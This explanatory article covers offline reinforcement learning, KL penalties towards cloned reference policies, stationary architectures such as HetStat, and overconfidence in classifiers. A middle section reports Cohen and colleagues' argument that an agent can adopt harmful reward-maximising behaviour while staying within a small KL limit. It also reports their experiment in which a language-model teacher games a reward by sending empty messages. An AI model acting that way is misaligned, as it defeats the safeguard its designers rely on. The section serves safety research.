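The critic has a similar problem with actions that are missing from its data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the training target for Q-learning, a standard way to train a critic:

y = r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the state that follows the action, and the target uses the critic's highest estimate for any action in s′. The maximisation may select an action that no one took in s′. If the critic overestimates that action's value, the error enters the target and spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

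This bias arises even if the errors are zero on average. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.15 too high on average. If this happens at every step and γ = 0.99, the overestimate can build up to about 15. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that errors probably vary more where data are scarce. The highest estimate is therefore especially likely to belong to an unfamiliar action.

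The problem can also occur without a neural network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a table of values with random initial entries. An action missing from the data keeps its random initial value, so the maximisation can select it if that value happens to be high.

Neural-network critics also tend to give their highest value estimates to actions near the limits of the allowed range. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) trained critics on recorded actions from four datasets and then searched for the actions with the highest estimates. The recorded actions averaged between 62% and 84% of the maximum possible size, depending on the dataset. The actions with the highest estimates averaged between 95% and 99%, and adding layer normalisation hardly changed this. The paper attributes this to ReLU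 networks extrapolating in straight lines, so an estimate that is rising at the edge of the data keeps rising up to the action limit.

A penalty for deviating from the clone can limit these errors by discouraging unusual actions. In unfamiliar states, though, the clone's undefined output determines the action if the penalty weight α is large, and the critic's undefined estimates determine it if α is small. Experience can correct the critic, because when the learner tries an overrated action, it receives the real reward and the critic's estimate improves. It can't correct the clone, which is kept fixed as the reference.

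### From early offline methods to current ones

Offline reinforcement learning uses only recorded data, so the learner cannot try actions to correct the critic. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the problem extrapolation error and demonstrated it with a simulated hopping robot. Even with a million steps of expert data, an algorithm soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

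In another test by Fujimoto and colleagues, two learners used the same algorithm and the same growing dataset, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other performed much worse in every trial. In response, the researchers developed a method that generates actions similar to those in the data and uses the critic to choose only among these.

Later methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. *SMAC* (2026) still describes errors in value estimates as the main difficulty for offline methods. According to the paper, most of these methods keep the policy's actions close to the data, exclude unseen actions from the training target or lower the value estimates for unfamiliar actions. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) also describes favouring actions that the data support as a common strategy.

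Lowering the estimates, known as pessimism, has theoretical support. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the error of one pessimistic method depends on how well the data cover the states and actions the best policy would visit, so the data need not cover the rest. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions* applies pessimism outside the action limits. It trains the critic to give the lowest possible value to actions at least 100 times larger than the robot can perform, so that the estimates tend to slope downwards beyond the data. It also multiplies the rewards by a constant and uses layer normalisation, which together reduce how much correcting the estimate for a recorded action changes the estimates for distant ones.

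Pessimism can still be necessary with a KL penalty. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, analysed data that the reference policy itself had collected. An estimator that treats its estimates as exact can fail when the temperature is low and many actions appear only a few times in the data. The pessimistic estimator avoids this failure.

### When the reference is rightly uncertain

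In all these examples, the reference was too certain about actions without evidence to favour them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can also fail when the reference is suitably uncertain. They consider an agent whose reward differs from what its designers want, so that earning nearly the maximum reward would be harmful. They assume the designers penalise the agent for departing from an imitation of trusted people, who would never behave that way.

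KL divergence depends on direction. Training an imitator makes the divergence of the trusted person from the imitator small, and the penalty limits the divergence of the agent from the imitator, but neither limits the divergence of the agent from the person. Suppose a person never takes some harmful action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01. An agent that matches the imitator, and so takes the action 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

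Theorem 1 by Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction. This method considers every predictor that a computer program can express and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits. It then adjusts the weights according to how well each predictor fits the recorded actions. Let E be an event that has never happened before, U the agent's goal and v any value below the best achievable one. Once E happens, there is a policy that achieves more than v, by the imitator's own model of the world, with a divergence from the imitator of less than

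(d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ))/ln 2

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x, d is a small constant, and ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The divergence is the total over all the agent's remaining actions.

The proof takes any predictor of human behaviour and changes it to predict nearly reward-maximising actions after E, which makes its program Δ bits longer. Until E happens, both predictors fit the data equally well, so the changed one keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. The three-unit steering network was built in a similar way, with a third unit that had no effect on any recorded state.

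An agent can therefore switch to the reward-maximising behaviour with only a one-time increase in divergence. If the program lengths and the constant add up to 100 bits, the bound on this increase is about 144 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms). Over a million actions, that averages 0.00014 nats per action, so the switch can stay within a per-action limit that looks strict.

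The result assumes that short programs can describe the event, the goal and the product vξ, that the agent is capable enough to find the reward-maximising behaviour, and that this behaviour is harmful. The bound does not depend on the amount of training data. More data only makes the simplest event that has not yet happened more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

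Gradient descent settles on one of the many functions that fit the data, so a neural network's output in an unfamiliar state can be arbitrary. An ideal Bayesian imitator keeps all of those functions and gives more weight to the simpler ones. The pedal policy gives nearly all its probability to full throttle at s = 5, so the penalty stops the learner from abandoning a bad action. With the Bayesian imitator, the penalty allows the agent to choose a bad action, because the imitator leaves some probability for many actions. Raising the policy's variance in unfamiliar states makes it easier to abandon a bad action, but it also gives a learner with a faulty reward more freedom to choose one.

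### A silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a teacher in a written conversation, and another played the student. A separate model scored how positive each of the student's replies was, and reinforcement learning trained the teacher to raise that score. The teacher's policy could not diverge from the original model by more than 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens.

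With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then also replied with empty messages, each of which received a neutral score of 0.5. Empty messages are short, so many fitted into one conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which the original model itself continued the pattern. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons and to those of the 10-nat teacher in 85%.

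Doing something for certain that the original model would do with a probability of 1 in 22,000 requires a KL divergence of 10 nats from that model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence, but this is a guess, since they did not count. They also acknowledge that the experiment tests only part of the theory. Silence is simple whatever the reward, so the result does not show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, and current models are too weak to test the full theorem.

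*ARMOR* (2026) reports a related effect in another language model. The usual penalty discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference but does little to stop the model from dropping other valid outputs, so the model can concentrate on a few shortcuts the reference already contains. Strengthening the penalty sharply reduced the divergence in the direction it measures, but the divergence in the opposite direction fell much more slowly.

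The theorem suggests that working out what earns reward in a new situation can be much easier than working out what a person would do there. A very short program can add up rewards, while a program that describes what people would do may have to be long. The gap may be smaller for real networks, which do not weigh every possible program and may generalise human behaviour better than the theorem assumes.

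Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used a KL penalty towards a predictive model, but this is no longer true. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 do not use one. When Lambert and colleagues trained agents to use a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set the penalty to zero. Lambert argues that models have less opportunity to exploit rewards that a program can verify, such as those for correct answers, than rewards estimated by another model. Lambert also notes that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions with a small divergence from the starting policy even without a penalty. This tendency does not rule out the problem Cohen and colleagues describe, because their theorem is about policies that behave badly despite a small divergence.

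## Networks built to return to a prior away from the data

A good reference policy for reinforcement learning has a small variance near the demonstrations and a large one elsewhere. Palenicek and colleagues write the ideal as

π₀(a | s) = p_D(a | s) if s is among the demonstrated states
π₀(a | s) = U(a) otherwise

where p_D is a model of the expert's actions and U is the uniform distribution over all allowed actions. With this reference, the KL penalty would keep a learner close to the expert in familiar states and would only reward entropy elsewhere. U acts as a prior, meaning the distribution the policy has before it sees any data.

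A table of action probabilities can meet this target exactly, because every row starts uniform and training changes only the rows for demonstrated states. A network needs an architecture in which the influence of training in one state fades with distance from that state.

### A nearly uniform squashed Gaussian

A squashed Gaussian can be close to uniform, but not exactly uniform. If the action is uniform between −1 and 1, the value u before the tanh has density ½(1 − tanh²(u)). This is a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than a normal one, with mean 0 and standard deviation π/√12, or about 0.907. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, passed through the tanh, gives actions from −0.9 to 0.9 a density between 0.44 and 0.62, compared with 0.5 for the uniform distribution.

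The table shows how the choice of σ affects the actions when μ = 0.

| σ before the tanh | Actions between −0.1 and 0.1 (%) | Actions beyond ±0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26 | 0 |
| 0.907 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 46 |
| 7.4 | 1 | 84 |
| Uniform distribution | 10 | 10 |

Away from the data, the policy should therefore return to μ = 0 and σ ≈ 0.9, not to an ever larger σ.

In the pedal example, the clone had μ = 4.1 and σ = 0.03 at s = 5. If a learner moved its mean to half throttle there, the difference between the means would add about 6,900 to the KL divergence. If the clone had returned to μ = 0 and σ = 0.907, moving the learner's mean to half throttle would add 0.18.

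### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which any finite set of function values is jointly normal. To define one, you choose a mean function m(s), often zero, and a kernel k(s, s′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at s and s′. A common kernel is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between the two inputs. It makes the function's values almost equal at nearby inputs and almost independent at distant ones. Every value has a prior variance of 1.

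Suppose the mean function is zero and there is one data point, with value y. At distance r from it, the function value is normal with

mean = y · exp(−r²/2)
variance = 1 − exp(−r²)

At distance 1 from the data point, the mean is 0.61y and the variance is 0.63. At distance 3, the mean is 0.01y and the variance is above 0.999, so the process has almost completely returned to its prior.

The kernel also determines which distances count as far. If r is first divided by a length scale of 2, the mean at distance 3 is still 0.32y. Someone has to choose the length scale or fit it to the data.

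With many recorded states S and actions A, the formulas become

mean(s) = m(s) + k(s, S) k(S, S)⁻¹ (A − m(S))
variance(s) = k(s, s) − k(s, S) k(S, S)⁻¹ k(S, s)

The vector k(s, S) holds the covariances between s and each recorded state, and the matrix k(S, S) holds those between the recorded states. Far from the data, every entry of k(s, S) is close to zero, so both corrections vanish. The plus sign that Rudner and colleagues print in the variance formula must be a misprint. It would make the variance at distance 1 from a single data point 1.37, so observing the function would make its value less certain.

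The mean of a Gaussian process's prediction is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the data, like the logits of the RBF networks that Hein and colleagues analysed. The Gaussian process also gives a variance, which rises to a fixed level as the mean shrinks toward zero.

### Results with a Gaussian process as the reference

Rudner and colleagues fitted Gaussian processes to demonstrations and used the processes as reference policies for a learner that was an ordinary network. On the door-opening task they had 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each, and the learner received a reward only for opening the door. The learner reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, an earlier method that keeps the learner close to the data without a separate reference policy, needed four times as many interactions.

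The door-opening comparison rules out better action predictions as the main reason a Gaussian process works better than a network as a reference, because all references shared the same mean and only the Gaussian process variance produced a learner better than that mean. The variances that failed included those from ensembles, which combine several networks, and dropout, which measures how much the output varies when random units are turned off. With these, the penalty left the learner much worse than the policy it was supposed to learn from.

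The choice of reference mattered less with more data. On a simulated running task with 15 demonstrations, references based on Gaussian processes, ensembles and dropout were all competitive, although the Gaussian process gave the highest return. With one demonstration, the Gaussian process did as well as with 15, and its advantage over the others grew.

The main drawback of using a Gaussian process as the reference is that evaluating it takes time proportional to the square of the number of recorded states. On the running task, a training epoch took 16 seconds with 1,000 recorded states, 18 with 5,000 and 47 with 15,000. With a network as the reference, an epoch took about 12 seconds regardless of the amount of data. For door opening with 5,000 recorded states, an epoch took 34 seconds with the Gaussian process and 20 with the network.

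Fitting the Gaussian process takes even more computation. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk, 2024) notes that the time needed for exact inference grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. But Rudner and colleagues note that demonstration sets usually have fewer than 100,000 points and that other researchers have scaled exact inference to over a million.

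A Gaussian process also has no network weights that the learner could start from. Palenicek and colleagues give this as a reason to use a network that behaves like a Gaussian process for both the clone and the learner.

### Features made of waves

The last layer of a network usually computes a weighted sum z = wᵀφ(s), where φ(s) is a vector of features from the earlier layers. Suppose the weights are random, with independent normal distributions of mean 0 and variance σ². Then z is also normal, and the covariance between its values in two states is

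σ² φ(s)ᵀφ(s′)

A network with random last-layer weights is therefore a Gaussian process, and the inner product of its features is the kernel.

The features determine whether this process has a sensible prior. With φ(s) = (s, 1), the features of a straight line, the prior variance is σ²(s² + 1). If σ = 1, the variance at s = 5 is 26, a standard deviation of 5.1, which would put about three quarters of the actions beyond ±0.9. ReLU features also grow with distance. Bell-shaped RBF features instead approach zero far from their centres, and so does the variance of z. This is harmless for a classifier, where zero logits mean equal probabilities, but a squashed Gaussian policy with such features would take actions close to 0 almost every time.

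Stationary features avoid both problems, because their inner product depends only on the distance between the two states. The simplest example is a pair of waves with frequency v, φ(s) = (cos vs, sin vs). By a standard trigonometric identity,

φ(s)ᵀφ(s′) = cos(vs) cos(vs′) + sin(vs) sin(vs′) = cos(v(s − s′))

The cosine is 1 when s = s′, so the prior variance is the same in every state. But one frequency is not enough, because the cosine returns to 1 after a full period. A state one period away from a recorded state would have exactly the same features.

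Using many frequencies solves this. If we draw D frequencies at random from a standard normal distribution and divide all the features by √D, the kernel is the average of cos(vᵢr) over the frequencies. At r = 0 every cosine is 1, but as r grows the cosines take different values and their average approaches zero. As D increases, the kernel converges to exp(−r²/2), the kernel from the example above. These features are called random Fourier features, and they let a network with a fixed number of weights approximate a Gaussian process.

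In these networks, training also has little effect on outputs far from the data. In Domingos's formula, a correction at a recorded state changes the output at another state in proportion to the inner product of the output's weight gradients at the two states. For the last layer's weights, this is the inner product of the two states' features, which is close to zero when the states are far apart. If these weights start at zero and the features stay fixed, the output far from the data stays near zero however long training lasts.

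### Periodic activation functions

Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, obtain the same kernels by choosing the activation function of a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. A hidden unit computes √2 sin(wx + b), where the bias b is uniform between −π and π. Averaging the product of its outputs at x and x′ over b gives cos(w(x − x′)), which depends on x and x′ only through their difference.

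The distribution of the weight w sets the kernel. A normal distribution gives the smooth kernel exp(−r²/2). A Student-t distribution has heavier tails, so it includes more high frequencies and gives a Matérn kernel, whose functions are rougher. Rudner and colleagues chose a Matérn kernel for the robot hand because its data are less smooth. Triangle waves and a periodic version of the ReLU also work, but they match the kernels only approximately.

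Meronen and colleagues trained networks on upright handwritten digits and then rotated the test images. All the networks lost accuracy at about the same rate, but the ReLU network became overconfident and those with stationary features did not. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers and on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are more like those in CIFAR-10. Every network could distinguish the new images from familiar ones to some extent. By one measure, the variance of its predictions, the ReLU network was less certain about the CIFAR-100 photographs than about the house numbers, even though the house numbers are less like its training images.

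Sendera and colleagues tested whether networks need periodic functions for this. Before showing a network with one wide hidden layer any training data, they adjusted it so that its random functions matched those of a Gaussian process for inputs between −3 and 3. The match broke down outside that range when the activation function was a small learned network, but held even after a large shift in the inputs when it was a learned mixture of sines and cosines. Fitting a network to behave well in one region therefore doesn't ensure the same behaviour elsewhere unless repetition is built into the architecture.

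However, these networks are harder to train. Meronen and colleagues found that two common approximations often estimated the uncertainty in the biases poorly, so they needed relatively many hidden units. A more accurate but slower sampling method worked with far fewer.

### HetStat

Watson and colleagues turned these ideas into a policy architecture called HetStat, short for heteroscedastic and stationary. Heteroscedastic means that the variance can differ between states. Only the last layer has a distribution over its weights, which avoids most of the difficulty of training a fully Bayesian network. For the walking and running tasks, the policy works as follows:

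1. An ordinary network turns the state into 12 numbers.
2. A layer with randomly drawn initial weights combines these numbers, and a periodic activation function turns the results into 256 features φ(s).
3. The last layer has normally distributed weights with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. Its output z is therefore normal with mean μᵀφ(s) and variance φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s).
4. The policy draws z and takes the action tanh(z).

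Robots with several joints have a separate μ and Σ for each action.

Before training, μ is zero and Σ is the same in all directions, so z has the same distribution in every state. Cloning then changes μ to fit the expert's actions and shrinks Σ in the directions of the recorded states' features. The features of a distant state are nearly at right angles to those directions, so z's mean there stays near zero and its variance near the prior level. The policy can therefore be precise in familiar states while staying uncertain in distant ones.

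Step 1 reduces the state to a few numbers because distances become less informative in high dimensions. Watson and colleagues recommend fewer than about 20, although they used 48 for the harder manipulation tasks. They depart from the theory by training the random weights in step 2 instead of keeping them fixed, because this made the clone fit the demonstrations much better. Training did not significantly change the overall statistics of those weights.

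Palenicek and colleagues use the same architecture and describe the random weights as fixed. When they train the variance, they stop its gradient before it reaches the features, so the features are trained only to predict the expert's mean action. Otherwise the network can treat a complicated part of the expert's behaviour as noise, raising the variance instead of improving the mean.

### Turning the clone into a reward

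Watson and colleagues developed HetStat to improve a cloned policy by reinforcement learning when the task's reward is unknown. They derived a reward from the clone itself, so the clone's behaviour away from the data matters even more than it does for a penalty.

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to p(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α), where p is the prior and Q is the critic's estimate. The derivation runs this formula backwards. If the clone q is already the best policy for some unknown reward, then

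Q(s, a) = α log(q(a | s)/p(a | s)) + V(s)

where V(s) depends only on the state. A term like V(s) can change the reward without changing which policy is best. Dropping it leaves what they call the coherent reward:

r(s, a) = α (log q(a | s) − log p(a | s))

The prior is uniform, with density 0.5 for actions between −1 and 1. In the steering example, the clone at s = 0.5 has μ = −0.55 and σ = 0.1. With α = 1, the driver's action of −0.5 gets a reward of about 2.4, and steering straight ahead gets about −13. The reward therefore favours the driver's actions in the states the driver visited.

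In an unfamiliar state there is no evidence for any action, so every action should earn zero reward. The logarithm of the ratio of q to p is zero only when they are equal, so the clone has to return to the prior there. A learner can then earn a positive reward by going back to the demonstrated states and acting like the expert, but gains nothing by staying away from them.

An ordinary clone can produce a very different reward. At s = 1, the pedal policy's typical action earns about 2.0. At s = 5, where its σ has shrunk to 0.03, full throttle earns about 10 and half throttle about −6,900. Full throttle earns five times as much as driving like the driver, solely because of how the network extrapolates. If the clone returned to μ = 0 and σ = 0.907, every action between −0.9 and 0.9 would earn between −0.13 and 0.22.

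Watson and colleagues tried to measure how much HetStat contributes by replacing it with an ordinary network. The rewards varied so much in size that training became numerically unstable, and they could not complete the comparison. The instability supports their view that the method needs a stationary policy, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

With HetStat, the method did at least as well as the clone on most tasks where it could interact with the environment. On some control tasks it succeeded with a single demonstration, even though the clone trained on that demonstration was ineffective. It struggled with a simulated humanoid whose state has 376 dimensions, on which cloning also worked poorly.

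Even with HetStat, the reward away from the data was not exactly zero, and the learner could exploit the remaining errors. The researchers therefore kept adjusting the reward during reinforcement learning, raising it on the demonstrations and lowering it on what the learner did. This was crucial when there were few demonstrations.

HetStat made no significant difference on the walking and running tasks when Watson and colleagues built it into IQ-Learn and PPIL, two imitation methods that learn a reward while they train the policy. This is probably because neither method used a clone as its reward or reference in that test. A policy that returns to the prior is mainly useful if something else in training depends on its probabilities in unfamiliar states. On harder tasks, the researchers added cloning and a KL penalty towards a HetStat clone. Both methods improved but remained less stable than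 the method with the coherent reward.

### XQCfD

*XQCfD*, which Palenicek and colleagues published in May 2026, returns to tasks that provide their own reward. It first trains a HetStat clone on the demonstrations and trains the critic on the same data. Reinforcement learning then starts from the clone's weights, with a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the clone. The penalty is zero at the start because the two policies are identical.

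They tested the method on 11 simulated manipulation tasks, such as placing a can, using a hammer and stacking blocks. The learner received a reward only for success. Most tasks had 200 demonstrations, and each result combined ten training runs.

The method lost little of the clone's performance when reinforcement learning began, while competing methods often lost most of it. On the can-placing task, the strongest competitors needed about a million more interactions to reach the same performance. On two of the hardest tasks, making coffee and stacking three blocks, it was the only reinforcement learning method that succeeded at all, though it improved on the block-stacking clone by only 10%. Where the clone succeeded in 20–30% of attempts, the method had little or no advantage over learners that simply included the demonstrations in their training data.

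These results reflect the whole method. To isolate HetStat's effect, the researchers replaced it with an ordinary network and kept everything else, including the KL penalty. HetStat clearly helped in 6 of the 11 tasks. In a separate test, they kept HetStat but replaced the KL penalty with an entropy reward. The learner then lost the clone's behaviour completely in 6 tasks and did not recover.

Only the coffee task needed both components. HetStat could still help by giving the penalty a better reference, even in tasks that can do without a penalty, because a penalty towards an ordinary clone could do more harm than no penalty. The tests changed one component at a time, so they cannot confirm this.

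HetStat may also make the learner's loss easier to minimise. The condition number is the ratio of a loss function's largest curvature to its smallest. When it is high, steps small enough for the sharply curved directions make very slow progress in the flatter ones. Palenicek and colleagues measured the condition number on only one task, can-placing, where HetStat lowered it by a factor of about 100. They attribute this to HetStat's consistent predictions away from the data, which would fit the earlier finding that a collapsing reference variance makes gradients explode.

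### Limits of the approach

A finite number of waves only approximates the intended kernel. With 128 frequencies (256 features if each has a sine and a cosine), the typical error at large distances is about 1/√(2 × 128), or 0.06. This is larger than the kernel's exact value at distance 3, which is 0.01. One recorded action would therefore still shift the mean in distant states by about 6% of the action's size, in an unpredictable direction. Halving the error takes four times as many features.

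The variance has a similar limit. A policy with 256 features has only 256 independent directions in which its weights can be uncertain. If training makes the weights certain in all of them, the variance is small in every state, familiar or not. Rudner and colleagues give this as the reason for using a full Gaussian process, which in effect has infinitely many features. Watson and colleagues found a related problem, that training the clone for too long left it with too little entropy to explore during reinforcement learning. They stopped training early to prevent this, and the right time to stop varied from 500 steps for the humanoid to 50,000 for some manipulation tasks.

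More seriously, HetStat measures distance between learned features, not between states. Its prior variance is the same for every input, but it returns to the prior only if the first layers give an unfamiliar state features unlike those of the training data. If a bright seam in the road produces almost the same features as a lane marking, a camera-based policy will steer along the seam with the small variance it has on a normal road. The overlap between dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' classifier shows that different inputs can produce similar features.

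Other researchers have addressed this by constraining the early layers so that different inputs cannot end up too close together. Watson and colleagues left out such constraints because they might worsen the policy's fit to the demonstrations. They report that HetStat was approximately stationary without them, and illustrate this with a single-input problem. That is weak evidence that it would be so on camera images, where a network has to discard most of the input to be useful. A Gaussian process applied directly to the state doesn't have this problem, but distances between raw images are a poor guide to whether two scenes are similar. Rudner and colleagues name image inputs as a subject for further research.

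Returning to the prior can also discard a correct extrapolation. At s = 3 in the steering example, a wide ReLU network trained under the conditions of Xu and colleagues' theorem would continue the driver's rule and correctly steer full left. A stationary policy would steer left or right with about equal probability. Such random steering is acceptable for a learner in a simulator, which can learn that left is better, but not for a car on the road.

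Generative policies, such as diffusion policies, are not built to return to a prior away from the data. HetStat depends on a last layer whose output is normally distributed, so that the output's mean and variance can return to fixed values. Nothing in the design of a diffusion policy makes its actions uniform when the images are unfamiliar, and the one that He and colleagues tested kept replaying recorded movements. Palenicek and colleagues plan to extend their method to generative policies, which can perform better on complex tasks, but they note that these policies are not stationary and are hard to improve with their kind of reinforcement learning.

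## Training for low confidence and estimating uncertainty

A designer who wants to keep an ordinary network can change the examples it trains on, replace its last layer, or combine several copies of it. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, where an equal probability for every class is an obvious fallback output for unfamiliar images.

### Training on outside examples

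Ordinary training leaves distant outputs unconstrained because no term in the loss involves them. Hein and colleagues add such a term, so that the loss becomes

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · E[maxₖ log pₖ(Z)]

The first part is the usual cross-entropy on N labelled images. In the second part, Z is a random image from outside the training distribution and pₖ(Z) is the probability the network gives class k. λ sets the balance between the two parts. With three classes, the second part is −0.02 for a prediction with 98% confidence and −1.10 for three equal probabilities, so minimising it pushes the network towards equal probabilities for these images.

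In confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), Z is noise. Half of the noise images have random pixel values, and half are training images with their pixels shuffled. The researchers blurred both kinds so that neighbouring pixels resembled each other, as they do in photographs. These noise images made up half of every training batch.

CEDA lowered the network's confidence on noise images, but small changes to a noise image could raise it again. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore searches near each noise image for the version that gives the highest confidence, and trains the network to be less confident on that version. The search can change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained in each way.

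| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| House numbers | Photographs of classrooms | 0.722 | 0.364 | 0.148 |

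Both methods greatly reduced confidence on images of house numbers and classrooms, although the networks had been trained to have low confidence only on noise. Neither method helped with the photographs in CIFAR-100, which resemble the training images. Classification errors on familiar images hardly changed.

The networks were still ReLU networks, so their confidence approached certainty far enough along a ray. ACET helped more within the valid range of pixel values. When the researchers scaled up noise images and clipped them to that range, the share of them that the network classified with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network, but only to 50.2% for the house-number network.

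Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned trained classifiers to give every class equal probability on a large, varied collection of web images instead of noise. If some classes are more common than others, one could instead train towards the label frequencies (the OCS), but equal probabilities worked well enough.

They set a confidence threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images and measured the percentage of familiar images it flagged by mistake. Outlier exposure cut these false alarms from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, it cut false alarms from 42.4% to 4.9% at a threshold that caught 90% of the unfamiliar texts.

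### How far the outside examples generalise

This approach has a weakness: someone has to collect the outside examples in advance, and the inputs that cause trouble may be ones nobody thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore used different outliers for training and testing. A house-number classifier trained with natural images as outliers also got better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs as outliers. The training examples thus don't have to resemble the inputs the classifier later receives.

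The outliers used in training have to be varied. Exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from 10 CIFAR-100 classes gave a detection score of 78.5%, and 30 classes raised it to 85.1%, but further classes added almost nothing. When the outliers were training images with added noise, the classifier just learned to recognise the noise. Hein and colleagues had more success with noise, though mainly on test images that looked very different from the training photographs.

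Even a varied collection of training outliers leaves predictions on distant inputs unconstrained. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) multiplied noise images by 10,000 in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure accepted all of these noise images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images.

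In the steering example, one could draw random offsets of up to 10 metres, leave out those the driver covered, and train the policy towards μ = 0 and σ = 0.9 on the rest. A few hundred offsets would cover this range well. But the policy would lose its correct extrapolation at 0.6 metres, and beyond 10 metres its outputs would follow straight lines again. No practical number of camera images could cover the possible images as densely.

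### An extra class that takes over far away

A classifier can also have an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, trained on outside examples. If the extra class has an ordinary linear logit, one of the original classes can still outgrow it along a ray. Rashid and colleagues avoid this by squaring the features. Let G(x) be the vector of features from the second-to-last layer. With k original classes, the extra class has the logit

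zₖ₊₁(x) = wᵀG(x)² + b

where the square applies to each feature separately and every weight in w must be positive. They call the method PreLoad.

Suppose there is one feature, equal to the distance t, and the largest original logit is 5t. Let the extra logit be 0.1t² − 10. At t = 20, the largest original logit is 100 and the extra logit is 30, so the network predicts the original class. At t = 60, they are 300 and 350, so it predicts the extra class. The two logits are equal at about t = 52.

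Their Theorem 4 guarantees that no original class approaches a probability of 1 along any ray. For that to happen, the gap between the class's logit and every other logit would have to grow without limit. If the class's logit grows without limit, so do the features, and the extra logit grows faster because it depends on their squares. If the class's logit stays bounded, the extra logit would have to fall without limit, but it can never be less than b. Theorem 6 shows that in a ReLU network the extra class eventually becomes the most probable one in almost every direction, provided at least one feature keeps growing along the ray.

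Both theorems describe a limit. In the example, the network is confidently wrong until t = 52, and where it crosses over depends on the trained weights. The outside examples therefore still matter for inputs closer to the data. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that CIFAR-10 classifiers accepted when they accepted 95% of familiar ones.

| Method | Noise multiplied by 10,000 (%) | Realistic test sets (%) |
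|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 | 51.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 100 | 11.7 |
| Extra class with a linear logit | 20 | 5.7 |
| Extra class with squared features | 0 | 6.0 |
| Probability model of the features | 0 | 38.0 |

The linear version's results on the scaled noise varied greatly between training runs. On realistic images it did as well as the squared version, so squaring the features matters only far from the training data. The probability model, which trained without outside examples, rejected all the scaled noise but failed to reject many realistic images. Good results far from the training data are therefore weak evidence of good results near it.

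### A Bayesian last layer

Outside examples are not the only way to limit distant confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the fixed weights of the last layer with a normal distribution that has mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. For an input with features φ, the logit of a two-class network then has mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ. Averaging the class probability over this distribution gives approximately sigmoid(z), where

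z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

ReLU features eventually grow in proportion to the distance t, and so do the numerator and the square root, so z approaches a constant. An ordinary network has only the numerator, so its confidence approaches 1.

The earlier example had a logit gap of 0.8t + 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9998 at t = 10. If the standard deviation of the gap equals t, the averaged confidence is 0.75 at t = 1 and 0.79 at t = 10, and it approaches 0.78 as t grows. With a standard deviation of 3t, the limit falls to 0.60, but the confidence at t = 1 also falls to 0.65. The predicted class never changes, because dividing z by a positive number can't change its sign.

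Theorem 2.4 by Kristiadi and colleagues puts the limit at no more than

sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ))

where λ is the smallest variance that Σ has in any direction. If training leaves almost no variance in some direction, this bound is close to 1 and guarantees little.

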